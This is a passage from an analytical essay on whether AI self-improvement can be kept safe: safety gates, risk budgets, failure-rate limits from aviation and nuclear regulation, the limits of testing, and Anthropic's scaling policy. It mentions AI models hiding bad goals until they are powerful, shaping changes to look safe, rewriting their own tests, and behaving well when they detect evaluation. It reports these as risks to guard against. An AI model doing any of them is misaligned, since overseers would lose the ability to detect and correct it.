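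But success in the early rounds is evidence of safety only if a flawed system would probably have failed in them. A system with bad goals might be too weak to do much harm in its first 30 rounds of improvement, or it might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. In either case, 30 good rounds are almost no evidence that the 31st will be safe. The total risk is still 2 per cent, but nearly all of it comes in later rounds, when people have become used to success.

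Real self-improvement probably involves both kinds of failure. A fault like the inherited security flaw in the Hyperagents experiment could enter at any step, and every descendant would then share it. So we need at least two estimates, one for the chance that the method is flawed from the start and one for the chance that each step introduces a new fault. If the first is 1 per cent and the second is one in 10,000, and either kind of fault would be fatal, the total risk over 1,000 steps is about 10 per cent, most of it from faults introduced along the way.

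### Could a gate go on accepting improvements forever?

An endless series of risks can have a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. Developers could therefore allow less risk at each step and, in principle, let a system improve itself forever while keeping the total risk below a fixed limit. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that with most automatic checks, this would nearly stop the improvements.

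In his model, a system keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A thorough check of each change would cost too much, so a cheaper gate accepts or rejects it. At step n, the gate would accept a share δₙ of unsafe changes and a share TPRₙ (the true positive rate) of safe ones. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first condition limits the total risk. The second rules out a gate that keeps everyone safe by rejecting everything.

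His proof concerns classifiers, which judge a change by its measurable features, much as a spam filter judges an email. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a classifier can let in fewer unsafe changes only by demanding stronger signs of safety, and it then turns away safe changes too. A standard inequality limits how good this trade can be:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how much the two groups overlap. Suppose δₙ falls like 1/n², which has a finite sum. If β can be 3/4, TPRₙ has to fall at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, which also has a finite sum. The system would then accept only a limited number of improvements, however long it ran. The argument works whenever δₙ falls like 1/nᵖ with p above 1. As Scrivens acknowledges, the argument doesn't cover some budgets that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

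He also calculates the most that any classifier could achieve in a finite number of steps N, if the δₙ add up to a budget B:

most safe changes accepted = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and Δ is the distance between the average safe change and the average unsafe one, in standard deviations. For a million steps, a budget of 1 and a distance of 1, the best possible classifier passes about 87 of a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only when it can guarantee that the change is safe. The second figure is correct only if the verifier recognises half of all safe changes.

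Scrivens's verifier checks how far a change moves the system's parameters. In one experiment in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a simulated robot steered around obstacles and never came closer to them than 0.326 units. Scrivens estimated that changing the robot's parameters by one unit could shift its path by at most 44.57 units, so any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, couldn't cause a collision on the routes he had checked. The verifier accepted all 500 such changes he tested, and all were safe. None of the 18 classifiers he tried on the same kind of robot met the two conditions. One accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes, and another, which he retrained every 50 steps, ended up rejecting everything.

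### What the figure of 87 depends on

This is a single-author preprint, and it seems to have no published reply. The formula is easy to check and does give 87, but it is harder to say what that number means for a real AI system.

A budget of 1 is loose. If every proposed change were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one would be 63 per cent. A budget of 0.01 would reduce that chance to 1 per cent, but the best classifier would then pass only about two changes in a million, which strengthens the case against classifiers.

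However, δₙ is the error rate for unsafe changes only, and most proposals might be safe. If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a budget of 1 leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever accepting an unsafe change. A board that tolerates a 1 per cent chance could then raise the budget to 10, and the classifier would pass about 550 safe changes in a million. The board therefore needs to know how often the system proposes unsafe changes before it can set a sensible budget, and that rate may change as the system changes.

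The result is most sensitive to Δ. The middle column of the next table shows how often the best classifier, given one safe change and one unsafe change, would correctly identify which is which.

| Distance Δ | Tells the two apart | Most safe changes passed in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 76% | 87 |
| 2 | 92% | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 98% | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 99.98% | about 600,000 |

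At a distance of 5, a classifier does better than the verifier in the comparison. Scrivens measured distances between 0.059 and 0.091 for three simulated robots, which would make classifiers almost useless. He changed the robots' parameters at random, though, so these measurements are weak evidence about changes that an engineer or an AI makes for a reason. Good tests might separate safe changes from unsafe ones much better. But an AI with bad goals might design its changes to look safe, which would shrink the distance again.

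The distinction between classifiers and verifiers is also not sharp, because both depend on having information that separates safe changes from unsafe ones. Changes that stay close enough to a system with a margin of safety are all safe, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap in that region in the way the proof requires. The distance check works there because it uses a fact that the classifiers' features leave out.

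Counting accepted changes also overstates how much improvement the verifier allows, because the changes it accepts have to be small. The best controller Scrivens found within the permitted distance improved performance by about 3 per cent. To go further, he had to check the new controller thoroughly and define a new region around it.

For language models, the guarantee is much narrower than a guarantee of benevolence. Scrivens tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and defined it as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A deceptive model could meet this definition, since it could still predict text very well. All 50 changes he tried within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 he tried outside it. The permitted distance also depended on an estimate of how fast perplexity can change, which he multiplied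 by five for safety. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, his mathematical bound allows only about two training steps.

He also trained a model of that size for 200 steps, drawing a new region 42 times, and detected no violations. But when he replaced the safety check with a stricter one that used 50 prompts, it caught 20 violations the simpler check had missed. Each new region is only as safe as the check at its centre, so errors in that check can add up over 42 regions just as they would over 42 ordinary steps. Scrivens says the experiment validates the mechanism, "not the adequacy of the safety oracle" (the check).

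### Losses too small to reject

A gate that judges each change as either safe or unsafe can still let a system deteriorate through many changes that each look acceptable. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in medical software that its makers keep updating. Suppose regulators approve any new version that is at most 1 per cent worse than the last one. After 50 approvals, the software could have lost nearly 40 per cent of its original performance, although every version passed. This is called "bio-creep". Regulators could prevent it by comparing each version with the original instead of with the previous version.

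An AI could do something similar to itself. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent comes to no harm from being able to modify itself, provided that it judges the consequences by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that fall slightly short of this. One of them values a reward at the next step at γ times the same reward now, where γ is less than 1, and may choose any action that comes within ε of the best one. If it can earn at most 1 at each step, the value it has lost by step t can be as much as

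min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is everything the agent could have earned from then on. The first term grows exponentially because the agent gives little weight to damage far in the future. A loss of L at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) × L, and the agent may accept a modification that causes it if that discounted loss is below ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent tolerates errors of only a thousandth of all it could earn, yet it could have lost everything by step 67. With γ = 0.99, this takes more than 900 steps.

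Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong value of γ. These agents protect their existing goals and beliefs, so the damage stays the same size. For example, if their goals are wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the loss never exceeds 2 per cent of the total.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way it likes and that nobody corrects it, so the result gives no probability that a real system would decay. But it does undermine the argument that a system with good goals will keep them because it wants to, since wanting to may not be enough if the system makes small mistakes and cares less about the distant future. It would help a great deal if people could still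 correct the system.

Researchers have only begun to measure drift in actual models. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on 189 tasks. The model answered each task, received feedback on its answer in a new prompt and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. The paper's Goal Drift Index compares the model's later answers with its first one. It gives 38 per cent of the weight to changes in meaning, 29 per cent to changes in the statistical distribution of answers, 21 per cent to layout and 12 per cent to vocabulary. The paper sets the critical level at 0.44, based on a small set of practice tasks.

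| Type of task | Quality before and after | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

In more than half of the 170 rule violations, the model made something up. Truthfulness also improved least, which fits the common worry that qualities improve more slowly when people can't easily check them.

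The low drift figures are less informative. A run stopped when drift passed 0.44, so the averages could hardly have been far above that. Sahoo and colleagues assumed that drift would be higher without monitoring, but ran no comparison to test this. They also give two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within 20 rounds, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent.

More importantly, the model's weights never changed, so the "improved" model was the same model with a different prompt. The index also measures how far answers have moved from the first one, so correcting a mistake counts as drift, while a model that had bad goals from the start and kept giving the same answers would score zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect bad initial goals and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. Their method could warn developers that a system's behaviour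 is changing, but it can't show that the system's goals are good.

Pu and colleagues cite other evidence that drift occurs, from research in which even harmless extra training made a model less safe. But they found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods mostly measure gains in ability and seldom also test whether the safety rules still hold.

### Spending a risk budget

Wu and colleagues have turned the idea of a shrinking risk into a working procedure, as a practical substitute for the proofs that a Gödel machine needs. They fix a total risk R of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, and allow attempt number k a share of it:

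share for attempt k = R/[k(k + 1)]

If R is 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent, the third 0.42 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many attempts follow. Since the method only adds the shares, the attempts don't have to be independent.

A test of this method used a program that classifies images. The first candidate was compared with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. It was right on 3,941 that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right, so it replaced the current version. The next candidate was right on 401 images that this new version got wrong, and wrong on 405 that it got right, so it was rejected. The two attempts used two-thirds of the budget, because a failed attempt uses as much of it as a successful one.

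As the shares shrink, real improvements become less likely to pass. In one simulation with at most 512 observations per attempt, a modest improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing at a 5 per cent risk level, but less than a 5 per cent chance at the stricter level set for the tenth attempt. Collecting more evidence solves this, and the amount needed grows surprisingly slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test, by which detecting an average gain of 0.1 nine times out of ten takes about 2,400 observations at the first attempt and about 6,300 at the thousandth, even though the thousandth attempt's share of the risk is 500,000 times smaller.

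This suggests a way past the ceiling Scrivens calculated, which assumes that the gate has no more evidence about the millionth change than about the first. Wu and colleagues derive a related limit for tests whose evidence has a fixed maximum strength, and note that the limit may not apply if the evidence gets stronger over time. The resources needed to get that evidence would then determine how far a system can improve. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation set the ceiling on reliable improvement for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

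The shrinking budget had modest benefits in practice. In four simulated settings, 3 to 4 per cent of runs included a mistaken change when every test had the same 5 per cent risk level, compared with 0.2 per cent or less under the shrinking budget. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and systems using it ended up less capable because they missed more real improvements. The guarantee also does not cover how bad a mistake might be, which is the main concern when a mistake could be fatal.

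Suppose a company applied the same schedule to the risk of catastrophe, with a total of 1 per cent. It could accept 0.5 per cent for its first self-improving system, 0.17 per cent for the next and 0.08 per cent for the third. For the tenth, it could accept only one in 11,000. But if the possibility of a flaw in the safety case adds 0.1 per cent to the risk of each step, the company would have to stop after two steps.

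The company could go further if a single flaw would undermine all its safety cases. It would then set aside 0.1 per cent for that flaw once, and divide the remaining 0.9 per cent among faults that could enter at particular steps. With 100 planned steps, each could carry a risk of about one in 11,000. This is an advantage of relying on one well-tested argument for many steps, as the distance check does within its region. But the company would need good reason to think that the flaw is shared, and that the argument still applies to a much more capable system. If it's wrong about either, the risk grows with every step.

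Wu and colleagues also require developers to reserve part of the risk budget for each attempt before they see its results, to count attempts that fail or are cut short, and to continue the same count after a restart. For an AI company, this would mean that a new model generation gets only what is left of the old budget. The tests, the test data and the record of the budget must also stay out of the system's reach, and any change to them needs a separate argument. This seriously restricts recursive self-improvement, because a system that rewrites its own method of improvement may also try to rewrite the tests.

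## The failure rates demanded of reactors and aircraft, and whether testing could show that an AI meets them

A risk budget is useful only if its total is reasonable and somebody can check that each step stays within it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked on both problems for decades. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants a similar limit for AI, with at most about a one in 100 million chance of human extinction per year. There are good arguments for a numerical limit, but testing couldn't show that a self-improving AI meets one as strict as his.

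### Where the limits for aircraft and reactors come from

In American aviation, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this limit among others from safety-critical industries. Regulators based it on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system faults together a risk of one in ten million per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults and divided the risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

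For nuclear reactors, international guidance sets a goal for severe core damage of less than about one in 10,000 per year at existing plants and one in 100,000 at new ones. Engineers estimate the frequency by tracing each chain of events that could lead to a meltdown and combining the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved, which they know from experience. They can roughly check the estimates against the operating record. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and at least five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The three at Fukushima had a common cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three in total. At the rate set as the goal for existing plants, we would expect about two. The difference is too small to show that the industry missed its goal, but if the true rate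 were 100 times higher than the goal, there would have been about 200 accidents.

Regulators seldom calculate such limits from costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most appear to copy them from other industries or countries, which may be why many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. This 100,000-fold difference is too large to reflect how much the two countries value lives.

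The shipping industry is an exception. Its regulators worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death, measuring the benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue.

Many regulators set two limits on risk. British nuclear rules treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer under such a rule couldn't stop its safety work just because the risk had fallen below the upper limit.

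### Russell's one in 100 million

PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's testimony of 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Russell put the yearly risk that people would find acceptable at around one in 100 million, and said it should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He reached a similar figure from nuclear safety in an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He argued that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

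The nuclear figure is doubtful. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes Russell as saying that European reactors have to stay below one in ten million per year. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's comparison as one in a million. Both figures are much stricter than the international goals for core damage.

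The step from a meltdown to extinction is more questionable, because it lowers the limit only by a factor of ten to 100. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, killing everyone would be a million times worse, and a proportionate limit would be one in ten trillion per year. Kent's similar calculation for colliders gave an even lower limit. Russell's limit is strict if judged by the risk to each person, which would be one in 100 million per year, 100 times below the usual limit for individuals. But it is lenient if judged by expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, it allows 80 a year, whereas the British level for accidents that kill 1,000 people allows one in 1,000 years.

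The comparison with asteroids ignores what people would gain from AI and the other dangers they face. In Binder's timing model, the acceptable risk of launching a superintelligence depends on humanity's yearly chance of extinction without it. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, a limit of one in 100 million would be right only if that yearly chance were one in a billion, which is the figure Kent gave for asteroids. So in this model the limit makes sense if asteroids are the only other extinction threat, but it is much too strict if nuclear war or engineered pandemics could also wipe out humanity.

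Russell thinks present AI development is nowhere near meeting any limit in this range. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and a few months later he told an audience in New Delhi that the factor was 10 to 50 million. The factor depends on which estimate of the danger he uses and whether it covers one year or many. A 10 per cent risk spread over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which is a million times his limit. His conclusion would hold despite an error of a factor of 1,000 in either direction, provided that the estimates of the danger are roughly right.

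Russell also wants to shift the burden of proof to developers. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he wrote that they should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared the requirement to a barrier across a racetrack and pointed out that nobody may sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it before meeting the safety requirements. Such a rule would stop a developer that might otherwise continue with no idea how dangerous its system was.

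### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues support numerical limits on risk but give them a more modest role. They call these limits risk thresholds and define them by how likely and how severe a harm may be. One advantage is that they help a company treat different risks consistently. A company that bases its thresholds only on what its models can do might guard heavily against cyberattacks while unknowingly accepting a far greater risk of losing control of a model. Expressing both risks in expected deaths or economic damage would reveal the difference.

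If a company sets a risk limit in advance, it also becomes harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, which is what Kent complained had happened with the collider at Brookhaven. Developers can still find cheaper or better safety measures, as long as they reach the required level. Regulators could ask for the reasoning behind each estimate and challenge it.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, people have a poor understanding of how the systems work, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting the path to a disaster into several events and asking different people to judge each one, so that no assessor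 can easily skew the overall estimate.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to put capability thresholds. Suppose a company accepts a one in 1,000 risk of losing control of any one model. It studies how that could happen and estimates that a model able to do a month of research without supervision would carry a one in 100 risk unless people reviewed all its work. The company could then make a month of unsupervised research its capability threshold, and require models past that threshold to have safeguards that it expects to cut the risk tenfold. When a new model is ready, testers only have to find out how much research it can do by itself, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

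If the true risk at that level is 10 per cent rather than 1, the company has still put its threshold in the wrong place, and no test of the model's abilities will reveal the mistake. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. Russell's more recent proposal goes further. It would require a developer to show that it meets a numerical risk limit before going ahead.

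Anyone who sets a risk threshold also has to say what it covers. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, but for a new danger, such as a rogue AI, they would limit the total. They warn against counting the risk from competitors' future systems as part of the background risk, since every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They also mention 12 months as a convenient period for a threshold to cover, which suits a company's business year. That would be too short for self-improvement, because a system might do harm only through a successor built two years later.

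### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

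e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would wrongly clear a system with a failure rate above 1 per cent at most one time in 20. Someone who had strong reasons to distrust the system before the trials may still be less than 95 per cent sure afterwards.

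The last column of the next table shows how long the trials would take if developers ran 1,000 copies of an AI at once and each trial took a minute.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 7 months |
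| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | nearly 6 years |

These times look manageable, and an AI is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because developers can copy it cheaply. But the table gives failure rates per trial, while Russell's limit is per year. If AI systems around the world made a billion decisions a year that could each set off a catastrophe, each decision's risk would have to be below one in 10¹⁷, and showing this would take 3 × 10¹⁷ trials.

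If developers find a failure and correct it, they have a new system, and strictly speaking they have to start the trials again. They also have to start again each time a self-improving system changes itself, unless they have some other reason to think the change harmless. Without such a reason, a system that modifies itself every night would never complete the seven months of trials.

### What engineers found out about critical software

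Engineers encountered these limits long ago with software for aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

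Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, removing the first six bugs cut one program's chance of failing on an input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

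Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. This works for hardware, where electrically isolated parts wear out separately. But programmers who work apart may still make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models used to check each other are likely to have the same problem, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

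Even a long test cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and would probably not see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

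The computer scientist Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini also pointed out how little a clean record shows about the future. Suppose we know nothing about a system's failure rate in advance and treat every rate as equally likely. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

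t/(t + s)

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for the next 1,000. To be 99.9 per cent sure about the next 1,000, we would need about a million hours without a failure. We could test for fewer hours if we had other good evidence that the system was reliable, but then our confidence would come mostly from that evidence.

Some software is easier to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli found that a system needs far less testing if it rarely has to act and is quick to test. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for a failure rate of one in a billion. An AI that made only a few major decisions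 a year might seem to qualify, provided that testers could reproduce those decisions realistically.

For most critical software, Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the requirement to a measurable level or to give up measuring. Russell has suggested avoiding this choice by building AI systems that are safe from the start, so that developers don't have to rely on testing. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compares making existing AI systems safe to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed, and calls the task hopeless. His approach would require developers to prove that a system is safe rather than estimate its failure rate, and for that they would need a formal definition of safety.

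### Why testing an AI shows less than testing an aircraft

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. That is reasonable for an aircraft, since air behaves the same way on a test flight as on a commercial one, but much less reasonable for an AI that is about to become more powerful. If a system can't yet disable its overseers, we can't learn from a million harmless conversations whether it would do so once it could.

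Even a small difference between the trials and real use can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose an AI passes three million tests, but one in 1,000 of the situations it later meets is of a kind that the tests never included. It might fail in all of those situations, so its overall failure rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, and another billion tests of the old kind wouldn't lower that figure. Häggström makes the related argument that no finite amount of testing can cover all the situations and instructions a model will meet. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after OpenAI released it in 2023.

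For benevolence, it isn't even clear that a test task is the right kind of trial. If we want to know how often a training method produces a system that stays benevolent after it gains power, each trial is a whole system that has gained power, and a failure might end the series. With so few trials, we need the exact formula instead of the rule of three:

highest rate we can't rule out = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

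After one generation without a catastrophe, the failure rate could still be as high as 95 per cent per generation. After ten, it could be as high as 26 per cent. We would need about 300 generations without a catastrophe to bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent.

The other major difference is that an AI, unlike an aircraft, may be able to tell when it is being tested. Häggström argues that tests are useful only if the model isn't both able and inclined to deceive the testers. He calls the procedure largely circular because this is part of what the tests are meant to find out.

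Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the model o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test cases. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test, and the researchers found evidence that this suspicion itself made covert actions rarer, so the training may have helped less than it appeared to. Even 0.4 per cent is one in 250, thousands of times more than one in a million. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

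How much confidence we gain from testing depends on how reliably a model recognises tests. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has bad goals, and that a model with bad goals would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests. After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the chance of bad goals would fall to about one in 200,000. Now suppose that one in five models with bad goals would recognise every test and behave well in it. The same 1,000 tests would then leave a chance of about 2 per cent, and a million more would not noticeably reduce it.

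A model that recognises nine tests in ten, more or less at random, is much less of a problem. It still misbehaves in some of the rest, so testers can compensate by running ten times as many tests. This is a good reason to develop tests that models can't easily recognise, even if some models will still recognise most of them. Running more tests wouldn't help if the model always recognised the ones that gave it a chance to do serious harm, and these are the hardest to make realistic.

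### Deciding without an agreed probability

Since tests can't supply the probability of a catastrophe, decision-makers have to rely on judgement, and experts disagree widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within ten years. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Whitworth cites estimates of 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai, while Russell says that engineers at leading AI companies have told him 60 or 70 per cent. Sarah Erfani told Mint that she didn't expect "doom and gloom in the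 next five years".

Some of these people are answering different questions. Amodei's figure is for catastrophic harm to humanity, Hubinger's is for extinction by a certain date, and Erfani could agree with both if the danger lies more than five years away. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people in this debate define neither the hazard nor the outcome. "AI" doesn't name a hazard precisely, and he asks which outcomes would count as similarly bad. His complaint is fair, and a good reason to ask about one specific step, such as letting a particular model train its successor without supervision.

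Even with a precise question, the experts would lack a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which they could count the failures. The risk looks very low if a self-improving AI is compared with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and high if it is compared with the first versions of complex software, which nearly always contain serious faults. There is no agreed way to choose between these comparisons. Russell testified that he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from, beyond being people's best guesses.

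Averaging the guesses doesn't settle much either, because the result depends on the kind of average. Suppose four experts put the risk of a step at 0.01, 1, 10 and 60 per cent. The ordinary average is about 18 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four figures and takes the fourth root, is about 1.6 per cent. A board with a limit of 5 per cent would stop if it used the ordinary average and go ahead if it used the geometric mean.

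A range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, may be more honest than a single figure. Someone who can't choose between 10 and 60 per cent doesn't have to invent a number in the middle. A range can also be enough to decide. If the limit is 3 per cent, as in Bostrom's model when the risk halves every year, every figure from 10 to 60 per cent leads to the same answer. Any figure the experts above have given also leads to that answer under Russell's limit. But a range of 0.5 to 20 per cent doesn't show whether the risk is above or below 3 per cent. A cautious board would then use the upper end, while a bolder one might use the middle. That choice is partly about values, and the board should make it before seeing the range.

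Always using the upper end of the range can rule out every option, because someone can usually imagine how any action, including waiting, leads to disaster. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the range. If one extreme pessimist can stop a project, the board needs a rule about whose estimates count, and the people who disagreed about the probability may well disagree about that rule too.

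Some decisions depend only on the difference an action makes. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, doesn't know how worried to be about extinction, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is true whether the probability starts at 50 per cent or 1 per cent. The 0.1 is a guess, but he can act on it without first settling how likely extinction is.

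The same reasoning can help with the decision to let an AI improve itself. Suppose going ahead now carries a risk of 1 per cent if alignment is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard, while waiting two years carries a total risk of 0.5 per cent if it is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard. Waiting is safer in both cases, though a board that looked only at the two ranges might miss this because they overlap. People who disagree about how hard alignment is could still agree to wait, unless they think two years of benefits are worth the extra risk.

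## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies closest to self-improving AI, each have written rules that name levels of automated AI research at which they will strengthen their safeguards. These thresholds depend on what a system can do, and none includes a maximum probability of catastrophe. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, so its rules are the best available example of how such a threshold works in practice.

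### Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. In one, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three things have to hold:

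- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

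Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computation and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

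In March 2025 Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Version 3.4 has no such lower threshold, though Anthropic says adding one may be sensible.

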